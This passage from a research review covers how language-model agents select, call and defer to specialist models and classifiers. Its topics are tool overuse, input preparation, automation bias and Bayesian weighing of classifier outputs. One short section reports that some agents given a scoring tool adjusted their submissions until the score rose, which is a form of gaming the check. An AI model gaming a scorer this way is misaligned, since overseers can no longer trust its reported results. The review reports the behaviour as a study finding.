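Other experiments found needless tool calls to be much more common. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, offered models only tools that were irrelevant to the request. Leading models called no tool 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. The researchers also gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, tools for school mathematics problems that the models could usually solve alone. Average accuracy fell from 93.2% without tools to 86.4% with them. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the researchers used the same tool-free attempts to select the easy problems and to calculate the 93.2% baseline. Lucky attempts therefore raised the baseline but not the score with tools.

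Telling an agent in general terms to limit its tool calls does little. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" left their behaviour almost unchanged, even though their internal activity indicated whether they needed a call. Stronger discouragement also cut calls that the hard tasks needed.

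A tool can also make an agent's answers worse even when the agent doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions in ten fields, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not answer the question. For example, they asked for the capital of Australia with a tool attached that looked up data about places. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, yet its score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. It correctly named an anemometer without the tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the tool was attached. The scores of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but also led models to skip some calls they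 needed to make.

Newer models still make needless calls. In *MS-Eval* (2026), where agents can delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, GPT-5.6 Sol had an over-delegation rate of 93.5% and did no better than a single agent. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that handing questions to another language model did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions about events after the first model's training data ended, it could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better when it used the tools directly.

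### Choosing from a long list

Descriptions of a few specialist models fit easily into a prompt, but a hospital or research platform may have hundreds of models. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model, found the right tool 98.4% of the time among 10 tools and 88.2% among 100. In *JTPRO* (2026), accuracy fell between 300 and 1,000 tools, even for frontier models with room for all the descriptions. Showing the model only the 20 closest matches recovered part of the loss, and rewriting the descriptions to distinguish similar tools also helped.

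A long list of tools can also make an agent less likely to call any of them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less likely to use tools when given all 158 tool descriptions. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell when researchers added tools with similar meanings. For specialist models, similarity is probably a bigger problem than the length of the list, because three chest X-ray classifiers from three hospitals may have nearly identical descriptions but make quite different mistakes.

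The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search picks a few candidates and the agent chooses among them. *TRACER* (2026) bases the search on the calls the agent has already made. With 128 tools for retail and telecom tasks, it raised GPT-5.4's selection accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9% and shortened the prompt by 80%. In *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), retrieval helped little with simple requests and became a severe bottleneck for hard ones.

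A strong backbone model can do much of the search for tools itself. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a search function over more than 18,000 tools in a simulated software company. Averaged over six models, agents scored 13.8 points higher with hand-picked tools than with a web browser, and 5.4 points higher than with a browser when they had to search for their tools. Having to search therefore lowered the average score by about 8 points, but GPT-5 did almost as well with search as with hand-picked tools. On the hardest tasks, which involved repairing applications on a real cloud platform, even the best models failed almost completely.

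### The right tool with the wrong input

After picking the right classifier, an agent still has to prepare the input, run the model and convert the output, often in several steps, and mistakes carry over from one step to the next. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty et al., 2026) measures how often a model makes the correct call when all earlier steps are correct (*p*) and when it continues from its own earlier steps (*g*). The share of correct calls lost to its own earlier mistakes is 1 − *g*/*p*. For Llama-3.1-8B on six-step tasks, *p* was 0.572 and *g* was 0.179, a loss of 69%. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps.

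The tasks were artificial, and the models only had to copy numbers as arguments. As a result, all 389 errors they made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool. Preparing an input for a specialist model, such as scaling the pixels of an X-ray, is harder than copying a number, so these results provide little evidence about mistakes in preparing inputs.

Longer sequences of tool calls are also harder for agents. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o agents with 61 machine-learning tools on 15 data-science competitions. Agents working in the ordinary loop struggled to produce valid sequences of calls, but structured feedback and splitting the problem into sub-tasks helped. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports substantial progress on single-turn tool use but also reports that failures compound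 as tasks get longer.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) compared the stages of a tool call by disturbing the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Disturbed outputs were the main source of failure.

### Four specialist models and 18,240 runs

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* tests the whole sequence, from finding a model to submitting predictions. A coding agent works in a sandbox with a GPU, a command line, web access and a folder for each specialist model. It is given four tasks, each chosen to make a different step difficult. One is to estimate a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. Another is to recognise promoters, the regions of DNA where the reading of a gene begins.

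| Task | Specialist | Difficult step | Backbone alone | Specialist | Agents, average | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift of 20 galaxies (R²) | AstroCLIP | preparing the images | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 76.3% |
| Promoters among 613 DNA sequences (Matthews correlation) | DNABERT-2 | fine-tuning the model | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 89.3% |
| Folding of 300 RNA sequences (F1) | RiNALMo | turning predicted contacts into valid structures | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 61.7% |
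| 152 astronomy questions (accuracy) | AstroSage | declining to use it | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | 95.3% |

The researchers tested every combination of the levels of five factors, which gave 432 configurations per task, and ran each configuration five times. Further runs with other models and with a checking tool brought the total to 18,240. The three right-hand columns of the next table show each factor's effect on the share of the backbone-to-specialist gap that the agent closed. The effect is the difference in that share between the factor's best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs.

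| Factor | Levels | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | nothing extra; the name of the specialist; also how to load and call it; also a full recipe for the task | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Backbone | Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | none; written at each step and then discarded; written and kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
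| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Self-checking | not requested; requested; also report an expected score; also do not submit without convincing evidence | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The agents had little trouble finding the right model. They ran AstroCLIP in 99.3% of the redshift runs, DNABERT-2 in 94.7% of the promoter runs and RiNALMo in 99.3% of the RNA runs, and they ran a wrong model in fewer than 1%. The choice was easy, though, because the sandbox held only two or four models and their fields hardly overlapped.

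Agents often failed to run the model correctly. On the redshift task, 53.8% of finished runs did not clearly beat predicting the average redshift for every galaxy. AstroCLIP needs images with a particular brightness scaling and crop. If the agent skips this step, the model still runs, but its outputs for different galaxies are nearly the same. The full recipe includes the code for this step, and every finished run with the recipe matched the specialist's 0.753. When agents had instructions for loading and calling the model but no recipe, 66% to 76% of finished runs still failed, depending on the time limit.

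The information given to the agent therefore had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of backbone size. Some of this is unsurprising, because the top level gives the agent a worked solution. On redshift, the levels below the recipe barely helped, and their average R² stayed between −0.38 and −0.71. Longer prompts alone may not help much, since the gain came from exact preparation steps. A developer can also put these steps into the code of a dedicated tool, as MedRAX does with cropping.

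More information had no offsetting cost. Runs became cheaper and shorter, and the agents' forecasts of their own scores came closer to the truth.

The effect of extra time depended on the rest of the configuration. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes added 0.025 to the share of the gap that the largest backbone closed, but subtracted 0.067 from the smallest backbone's share. Part of that drop arises because weak runs that would have run out of time now finish and count. It disappears in a comparison limited to configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

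For Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks (1.59, 1.88 and 1.80), ahead of information (0.52, 1.29 and 1.68). Sonnet 5 made fewer than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and about a fifth as many errors, yet it closed slightly less of the gap (0.828 against 0.870). It spent 73% of its time waiting for code to run, compared with 55% for the Qwen model. All three limits are short for a current agent, so the result may not apply to jobs that run for hours.

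The researchers repeated a smaller version of the experiment in medicine. On 300 heart recordings, the specialist model ECGFounder was right 95.0% of the time, while the backbone alone, reading plots of the recordings, was right 38.7% of the time. Information again had the largest effect (1.08), followed by backbone size (0.81) and the time limit (0.11).

### Why one run says little

In 42% of the configurations, some of the five identical runs finished and others ran out of time. This share ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. Among runs that beat the trivial strategy on the first three tasks, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the rest.

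That share is also the reliability of a single run as a measure of its configuration. If *r* is the reliability of one run, the average of *n* runs has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.461, five runs give a reliability of 0.81, just above the usual threshold of 0.8. If failed attempts stay in the data, *r* falls to 0.394 and a builder needs more than six runs to reach the threshold. Comparing two tool descriptions from one run each is therefore close to guesswork, unless the difference is as large as the one the redshift recipe made.

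### Asking for a check, and providing one

Asking the agent to check its own work had the smallest average effect of the five factors. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format of its answer. The share of runs in which it compared its predictions with known answers rose only from 19% with no request to 22% with the strictest one.

The researchers then gave two of the models a tool that scores the current submission against the correct answers. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled at every prompt level. On the three tasks with a useful specialist, the average share of the gap closed rose from 0.822 to 0.923 for Qwen3.5-122B and from 0.865 to 0.889 for Step-3.7-Flash, an open model of similar size. Runs also took longer and cost more.

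If a tool scores submissions against the correct answers, an agent could cheat by adjusting its submission until the score goes up. The researchers found signs of this in 4.4% of runs, and leaving those runs out barely changed the results. No deployed system has such a tool, but a builder could supply a set of labelled validation cases and a scoring script as a weaker substitute.

### A specialist worse than the backbone

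AstroSage is an 8-billion-parameter language model that specialises in astronomy. General models have since overtaken it. The agent's backbone model does much better on the 152 questions without AstroSage, so the agent should answer them itself.

The agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs. Their average accuracy was 0.685, and they answered about 43 fewer questions correctly than the backbone would have without help. A larger backbone hardly changed this. The three Qwen models averaged 0.626, 0.707 and 0.715 in order of size, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.679.

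The same thing happened in medicine, where the researchers offered agents BioMistral, an older medical language model, for 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. BioMistral alone scores 0.420, while the agents' backbone model alone scores 0.940. In all 180 runs, the agents used BioMistral and accepted its answers without correcting them. The best valid run scored 0.49.

In ToolFailBench, by contrast, most models almost never called a needless tool, but no tool in that benchmark looked able to answer the control questions. A share-price lookup, for example, clearly does not explain dollar-cost averaging. AstroSage does answer astronomy questions, but less well than the agent would. To decline it, an agent has to judge that its own answer would be better, and a description of what the tool does is not enough for that.

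### Why the agents did not decline

At three of the four information levels, the agent's instructions presented AstroSage as the model for the task, so some of the agents that used it were following instructions. The full recipe described in detail how to run it, and accuracy was lowest at that level, at 0.617. The 540 runs at the lowest information level are better evidence of whether agents choose AstroSage on their own, because the task information did not mention it. Almost all of these runs used it, and their average accuracy was 0.699.

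The agents also received no figures on AstroSage's accuracy. The README files name each model and link to its paper and code, and the four information levels add instructions for using the model but not its accuracy. Only 5% of runs opened one of AstroSage's links. Any that reached the paper would have seen a title claiming GPT-4o-level performance in astronomy. The researchers suggest that agents may assume a specialist beats a generalist, which would be a kind of authority bias.

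The checking tool partly tests this idea. Qwen3.5-122B used it at least once in 92% of its astronomy runs, usually only once, so it generally had a score for its submission before finishing. With the tool, its average accuracy rose only from 0.707 to 0.725, and Step-3.7-Flash's rose from 0.677 to 0.721. Missing information about AstroSage's accuracy therefore cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that has never tried the questions itself has no evidence that it would score 0.967, so a score around 0.7 on four-choice questions looks respectable. This fits the researchers' other suggestion, that the agents explore too little.

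Models are also poor at estimating which problems they can solve unaided. Zeng and colleagues had models answer mathematics problems 1,024 times each without tools, then counted their tool calls on the same problems. Models did not make fewer calls on problems they solved more reliably alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on those it nearly always solved without tools. The researchers blame training that rewards only a correct final answer, which does not penalise needless calls. Their evidence covers mathematics problems, not specialist models, but an agent with the same weakness would not recognise that it could beat AstroSage.

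The set-up probably also made it awkward not to use AstroSage. The agent has to submit a file of predictions and does most of its work by writing code. It is equipped to run models on a GPU, and its code can call AstroSage but has no ready-made way to call the agent's own backbone. To answer the questions itself, the agent would have to read all 152 into its context and write out the answers, and the system prompt warns it against reading large data files in full.

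The remaining factor is the wording of the system prompt, which says that tasks may need "domain expertise you might not already have", tells the agent to rely on authoritative sources instead of guessing, and encourages it to use the GPU to run models. An agent that takes this at face value has three reasons to prefer AstroSage. But the same prompt says that the available models "may or may not be relevant" and that deciding whether to use them is part of the task. The final submission form also lets the agent leave the model name blank.

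All 18,240 runs included the sentence about expertise, so the study cannot show how much it contributed. The medical repeat doesn't help, because the paper gives only one system prompt for all its experiments. In other studies, one sentence about a tool's scope restored many lost answers for Paturi and colleagues, but the phrase "only if necessary" had almost no effect in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. A direct test would rerun the lowest information level without the sentence, and then again with a line telling the agent that it may answer the questions itself. This would be inexpensive, since 720 runs of the astronomy task cost an estimated $63 to $102 for each Qwen model.

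## Weighing the classifier's answer against other evidence

An agent that has run a classifier correctly has a label or a score, and it usually has other evidence too, such as a patient's notes, the text of a paper or its backbone model's prior estimate of the answer. Bayes' rule is the standard for combining the two. It starts with how likely a claim was before the new evidence, then adjusts that figure by how much more often such evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

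### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of patients without it (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 patients have the disease, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 positive calls, or 8.3%, are right.

This classifier is correct for 90% of patients, but an agent that copies its positive calls is wrong 11 times out of 12. Its negative calls are much more reliable, since only 10 of the 8,920 patients it clears are sick.

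The sum is shorter in odds. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 1 to 11. That factor of nine is the likelihood ratio. Each further piece of evidence has its own ratio and multiplies the odds again:

| What the agent finds in the notes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease after a positive call |
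|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 | 8.3% |
| A finding five times as common among the healthy | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| A symptom ten times as common among the sick | 10 | 48% |
| That symptom and a blood result with a ratio of 5 | 50 | 82% |

Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among the sick and among the healthy. A backbone that detects the same shadow in the same X-ray adds little new evidence. If the two readings always agree, the chance of disease stays at 8.3%, but an agent that multiplies by nine twice gets 45%. Notes that were not part of the classifier's input are therefore more useful than a second reading of the image.

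### What the tool has to return

For this calculation, the agent needs, besides the label, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, measured on cases like its own, and the prevalence among the cases it will see.

A calibrated score can replace the first two figures, but only if the agent knows how common positive cases were in the data used for calibration. If half the patients in that data were sick, a score of 0.9 raises the odds of sickness from 1:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only 1% of patients are sick, the same score again means an 8.3% chance that the patient is sick.

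Many classifiers' raw scores are not calibrated. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) corrected its models' scores before using them as risks. For two models it used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies, and for a third it used isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. It then labelled any trial with a predicted risk of 10% or more as very high risk, because that was more than twice the average. An agent that reads 10% as "probably not" would miss that the trial is unusually risky.

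With more than two labels, the agent also needs to know which labels the classifier confuses. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write out Bayes' rule for this case. If the classifier returns label *v*, the odds of *v* against another label *y* go up by a factor of

*r* / ((1 − *r*) · *ν*(*v* | *y*)),

where *r* is the chance that a return is right and *ν*(*v* | *y*) is the share of its mistakes on *y* cases that come out as *v*.

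Suppose a classifier that sorts papers into 40 subjects is right 70% of the time. It answers *v*, but the backbone favours *y* over *v* by 4 to 1. If the classifier spreads its mistakes evenly over the 39 wrong subjects, its answer multiplies the odds of *v* against *y* by 91, and the agent should switch to *v*. If 80% of its mistakes on *y* papers are to label them *v*, its accuracy is still 70%, but its answer multiplies the odds by only 2.9, and the agent should keep *y*.

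### Base rates and stated reliability

Supplying these numbers does not ensure that a language model will use them correctly. *DIAG* (2026) gives an example of a model that ignored the base rate. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and 5% of them are defective, while machine B makes the other 40% with a 3% defect rate. Asked how likely it is that a defective item came from A, the model answered 5/8 (62.5%), using only the defect rates. The correct answer is 5/7 (about 71.4%). The error is small here, but if A made only 1% of the items, the same method would still give 62.5%, while the correct answer would be 1.66%.

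Kawada and Kellis measured something similar across twelve open models and more than ten million trials. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer before it saw any outside evidence, then showed it an answer proposed by a tool or a user. Under Bayes' rule, the model's earlier log-odds carry over in full, with a weight of 1. In multi-step arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested. At a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 20 to 1 behaves as if the odds had been only 3.3 to 1. The weight was lower when the proposed value came from a tool than when a user mentioned the same value.

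Stated reliability also has too little effect on a model's answers, at least in small models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-choice questions with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the predictor's answer by 361. It multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing. Both have only a few billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

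*Represented but misread* (2026) tested how models use a base rate by telling them what share of a set of texts was AI-written. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, adjusted their judgements too little. The post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted more than Bayes' rule prescribes, and the size of the adjustment depended on how the base rate was worded. A tool description needs to include the base rate, but a builder also has to check how the agent uses it.

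Choosing the better of two sources seems easier than weighing them case by case. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), most models bet on the stronger algorithm when they saw its track record, and the more capable model in each family did so more reliably. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, are now old.

### An agent with a graph classifier

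Wang and Vemuri directly tested whether an agent weighs a classifier's answer or just adopts it. They used three groups of research papers that differ in local homophily, the share of a paper's neighbours in the citation network that belong to its own subject. The graph classifier is most accurate when local homophily is high.

Three agents and the classifier alone each labelled the same papers. One agent could call the classifier. Another could look up as many as ten of the paper's neighbours and see the subjects of those in the training set. The third had only the title and abstract. The backbones were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

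The agent with the classifier could make three kinds of call. One returned the predicted subject with a confidence, and another returned the probability of a link to a given neighbour. The third returned an anomaly score, described to the agent as higher where the classifier was more likely to be wrong. The results for the largest backbone, averaged over five runs, were:

| Local homophily | Classifier alone | Agent with classifier | Agent with neighbour lookup | Agent without tools | Perfect chooser | Agreement with classifier |
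|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% | 97.6% |
| Middle | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 97.6% |
| High | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% | 99.2% |

The agent almost always gave the classifier's answer, and only 17% to 37% of its answers matched those it gave without tools. In 83% of queries it made only one call, so it read the label but not the score meant to flag likely errors.

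Copying the classifier's answer was defensible, though, because the classifier beat the unaided backbone by 14 to 29 points in every group. An agent that could not tell the groups apart would have lost accuracy by often preferring its own guess. The agent can be faulted for rarely looking for a way to tell them apart. It is unclear how much looking would have helped, however, because Wang and Vemuri do not report how well the anomaly score predicted the classifier's errors.

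The prompt also left little room for judgement. It required the agent to call tools first and to write exactly one line at each step, either a call or an answer. An agent that followed it could not write out any reasoning between a tool's return and its answer, whereas a current agent can write pages.

### Did stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri repeated the experiment with smaller backbones. The 0.5-billion model barely managed to call the tool. The other three compare as follows, with the oracle gap (the agent's distance from the perfect chooser) in points:

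| Backbone | Agreement at low / middle / high homophily | Oracle gap at low / middle / high homophily |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62% / 60% / 58% | 5 / 17 / 23 |
| 3 billion | 98% / 96% / 98% | 9 / 18 / 12 |
| 7 billion | 98% / 98% / 99% | 12 / 18 / 22 |

Agreement with the classifier rose sharply between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models and then stayed flat, so the claim that stronger backbones defer more is based on one step between two very small models. The 1.5-billion model disagreed with the classifier more often, but this left it 12 to 28 points less accurate than the classifier.

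The loss from copying the classifier was larger with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the 3-billion one. At high homophily it grew from 12 to 22 points, with an increase in all five runs. It did not change in the middle group, and the rise at low homophily was within the noise. The loss grew because the classifier was frozen, so an agent that copied it could not improve, while the other ways of answering got better with a stronger backbone. At 7 billion parameters, the agent with the neighbour lookup overtook the classifier at high homophily.

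The 22 points reflect a difference in tools as well as bad judgement. The perfect chooser could pick answers from the agent with the neighbour lookup, a tool the agent with the classifier did not have. Some of the answers that the second agent failed to choose therefore rested on evidence it never saw. A cleaner test would give one agent both tools, or leave the lookup answers out of the chooser's options, but Wang and Vemuri report neither.

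The copying is also partly specific to the Qwen family. With an English version of the original Chinese prompt, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B called the classifier readily but agreed with it only 53% and 60% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B still agreed 97.8% of the time. Disagreeing with the classifier more often made Mistral's and OLMo's results worse. They scored 32% and 36%, while the classifier alone scored 49% on the same papers.

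Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar on a second dataset of 11,700 Wikipedia articles on computer science. Agreement was between 96% and 100%, and the gap was positive in every group of every run. This time the gap was largest at low homophily (23 points) and only 3 points at high homophily, where the classifier was already right 96% of the time. The copying recurred, but a builder cannot assume where it will do the most harm.

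### A gate outside the agent

If the agent will not choose between sources, a gate, which is a rule or small model outside the agent, can choose for each case. Wang and Vemuri's gate measured how uniform the known labels of a paper's neighbours were. If the uniformity was above a threshold, it used the answer from the agent with the neighbour lookup, and otherwise the answer from the agent with the classifier.

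| Local homophily | Agent with classifier | Gate | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 18% | 41% |
| Middle | 44% | 41% | 62% |
| High | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| All three | 48.1% | 47.5% | 65.6% |

The gate recovered about half of the gap at high homophily and lost accuracy everywhere else. It appeared to gain seven points overall after the first run, but that gain disappeared with the other four runs.

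The finding of no net gain depends on the mix of papers, because the experiment counted the three groups equally. If the remaining papers split evenly between the low and middle groups, the gate gives a net gain once more than about 37% of papers are in the high group. A builder whose data exceed that share could still use the gate after checking it on enough labelled cases.

Wang and Vemuri then asked whether a better gate could do much more. They described each paper by the uniformity of its neighbours' labels, the classifier's confidence, the number of neighbours, and how much the neighbours disagreed. A learned router using all four features reached 49.6%, no better than a simple gate with a tuned threshold. They also tried a method with fewer built-in assumptions, which found the 31 most similar papers from the other runs and used whichever source had done best on those. That reached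 53.7%, and a coarser version reached 50.8%. The estimate that such features recover between a sixth and a third of the gap, here 17.5 points, comes from these two results. On the Wikipedia articles the share was only 12% to 14%.

The limit may still come from the method, because each estimate was trained on only 600 papers. More importantly, none of the four features came from the backbone's own reading of the title and abstract, which is the evidence a language model is meant to contribute. The limit applies to gates that use only the graph and the classifier. A gate that also used the backbone's confidence in its answer might do better, but Wang and Vemuri did not try one.

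The right gate depends on the backbone as well as the classifier. Kawada and Kellis work out the accuracy a source needs before consulting it pays off. Let *G* be the backbone's accuracy alone, *P*⁺ its accuracy after a correct return and *P*⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one. As long as a correct return helps more than a wrong one, the source must be right more often than

(*G* − *P*⁻) / (*P*⁺ − *P*⁻).

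A weak backbone might score 60% alone, 95% after a correct answer from the classifier and 20% after a wrong one. The classifier would then raise its score only if it were right more than 53% of the time. For a stronger backbone that scores 85%, 97% and 35%, that threshold would be 81%. A classifier that is right 71% of the time would therefore raise the weak backbone's score from 60% to 73% and lower the strong one's from 85% to 79%. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, the same evidence went from helping to harming as a model's own competence rose.

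### Forecasts with a price in the prompt

Tests with newer and larger models come mostly from forecasting. The model estimates the probability of an event, and its prompt includes the price from a prediction market, where a contract pays out if the event happens. These prices work well as probabilities, so the price stands in for a classifier's calibrated score, and the model's own evidence is news and documents. Improving on the price is hard for an agent because traders have read much of the same news. A medical agent may have more to add to an X-ray classifier's score, because the classifier doesn't use the patient's notes.

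*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that GPT-4.5 copied market prices from its prompts on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about future events. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

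Most entries on the ForecastBench leaderboard would have scored at least as well by submitting the market price unchanged. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the benchmark's own baseline models with and without the price, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while the unchanged price would have scored 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, which may use search and other aids, 204 scored no better than the price.

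Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against a tougher standard, the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. The median of the superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, came close, as did a system from the company Cassi AI that searches for news and combines several models' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It scored 5.7 points more than copying the price in the prompt would have, so a language-model system can improve on a good score it is given, though few do.

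In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) show where the loss comes from. For 856 questions with a market price, they asked GPT-5.1 whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the question only | 0.264 |
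| GPT-5.1 with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price added as plain context | 0.167 |
| The same, told to treat the price as a starting point and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% the updated forecast | 0.139 |

GPT-5.1 forecast less accurately than the market price even when it was shown that price. The documents it read led it to move too far from the price, or to move away from it in the wrong cases. Instructing it to start from the price and revise it removed about three quarters of the gap. Averaging the resulting forecast with the price then brought it level with the market, with a lead of only 0.001 that may well be chance.

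After the instruction, GPT-5.1 and the market fell on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases. GPT-5.1's forecast was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the market price was between 50% and 70%, but in just 6 of the other 32. Only the first split is within the range of chance. Dominus found a similar pattern across 423,396 forecasts, where forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. This suggests that an agent with a classifier should overrule a confident, well-calibrated score only on strong evidence, and spend its effort on the cases the classifier is unsure about.

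Blending a model's forecasts with other evidence by formula does not always improve on the other evidence alone. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market price scored 0.176 and the best of four models scored 0.217, where lower is better. A blend with 20% of the weight on the models' average scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), on heavily traded markets, a blend with about a third of the weight on the language model's forecasts beat both the forecasts and the price.

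Results are less encouraging for company earnings. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast earnings per share from company filings. Giving them the analysts' consensus raised the proportion of their forecasts within the range of analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but made the forecasts less accurate against the earnings companies later reported.

### Averages that look like weighing

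An agent can appear to weigh its sources when it is really switching between them. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models estimated a quantity from an image and a written range that disagreed slightly. The researchers varied how reliable each source was and calculated how much weight an ideal observer would give the image. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but 39% to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the written range. A measured weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model copied the text most of the time and read the image the rest of the time. Evaluators should therefore look at individual answers as well as the average weight.

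One way to check whether an agent has weighed the evidence is to make it show its calculation. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 collected evidence, discussed it in prose and then gave a probability that did not visibly follow from the discussion. The paper replaced this with an explicit base probability and a separate adjustment for each factor, and the resulting forecasts beat strong agents and the market reference. This is the same procedure as the odds table at the start of this section, with the model estimating the ratios, and a reader can check each of them.

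Other systems leave the language model out of the calculation. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), hybrid systems often pair a language model with a specialised forecasting model and give the language model the narrower role. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a language model turns a clinician's free-text notes on a child with suspected appendicitis into a fixed set of features. A tree-based classifier computes the risk from these features, and the language model writes a report around that number. This protects the score from the language model's errors of judgement, but anything in the notes without a matching feature cannot change the risk, however important it is.

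## What agents do when the classifier is wrong

An agent that copies its classifier's answers also copies its mistakes. People who work with automated aids do something similar. Researchers have studied this tendency for decades, first in aviation, and call it automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

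### Automation bias in people

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. An agent makes an error of commission if it reports a fracture because an X-ray classifier wrongly gave a high fracture score. It makes an error of omission if it leaves out a visible fracture because the classifier gave a low score.

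*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied people using software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more mistakes than people working without the software.

The closest human comparison for an agent that uses an image classifier comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

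| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

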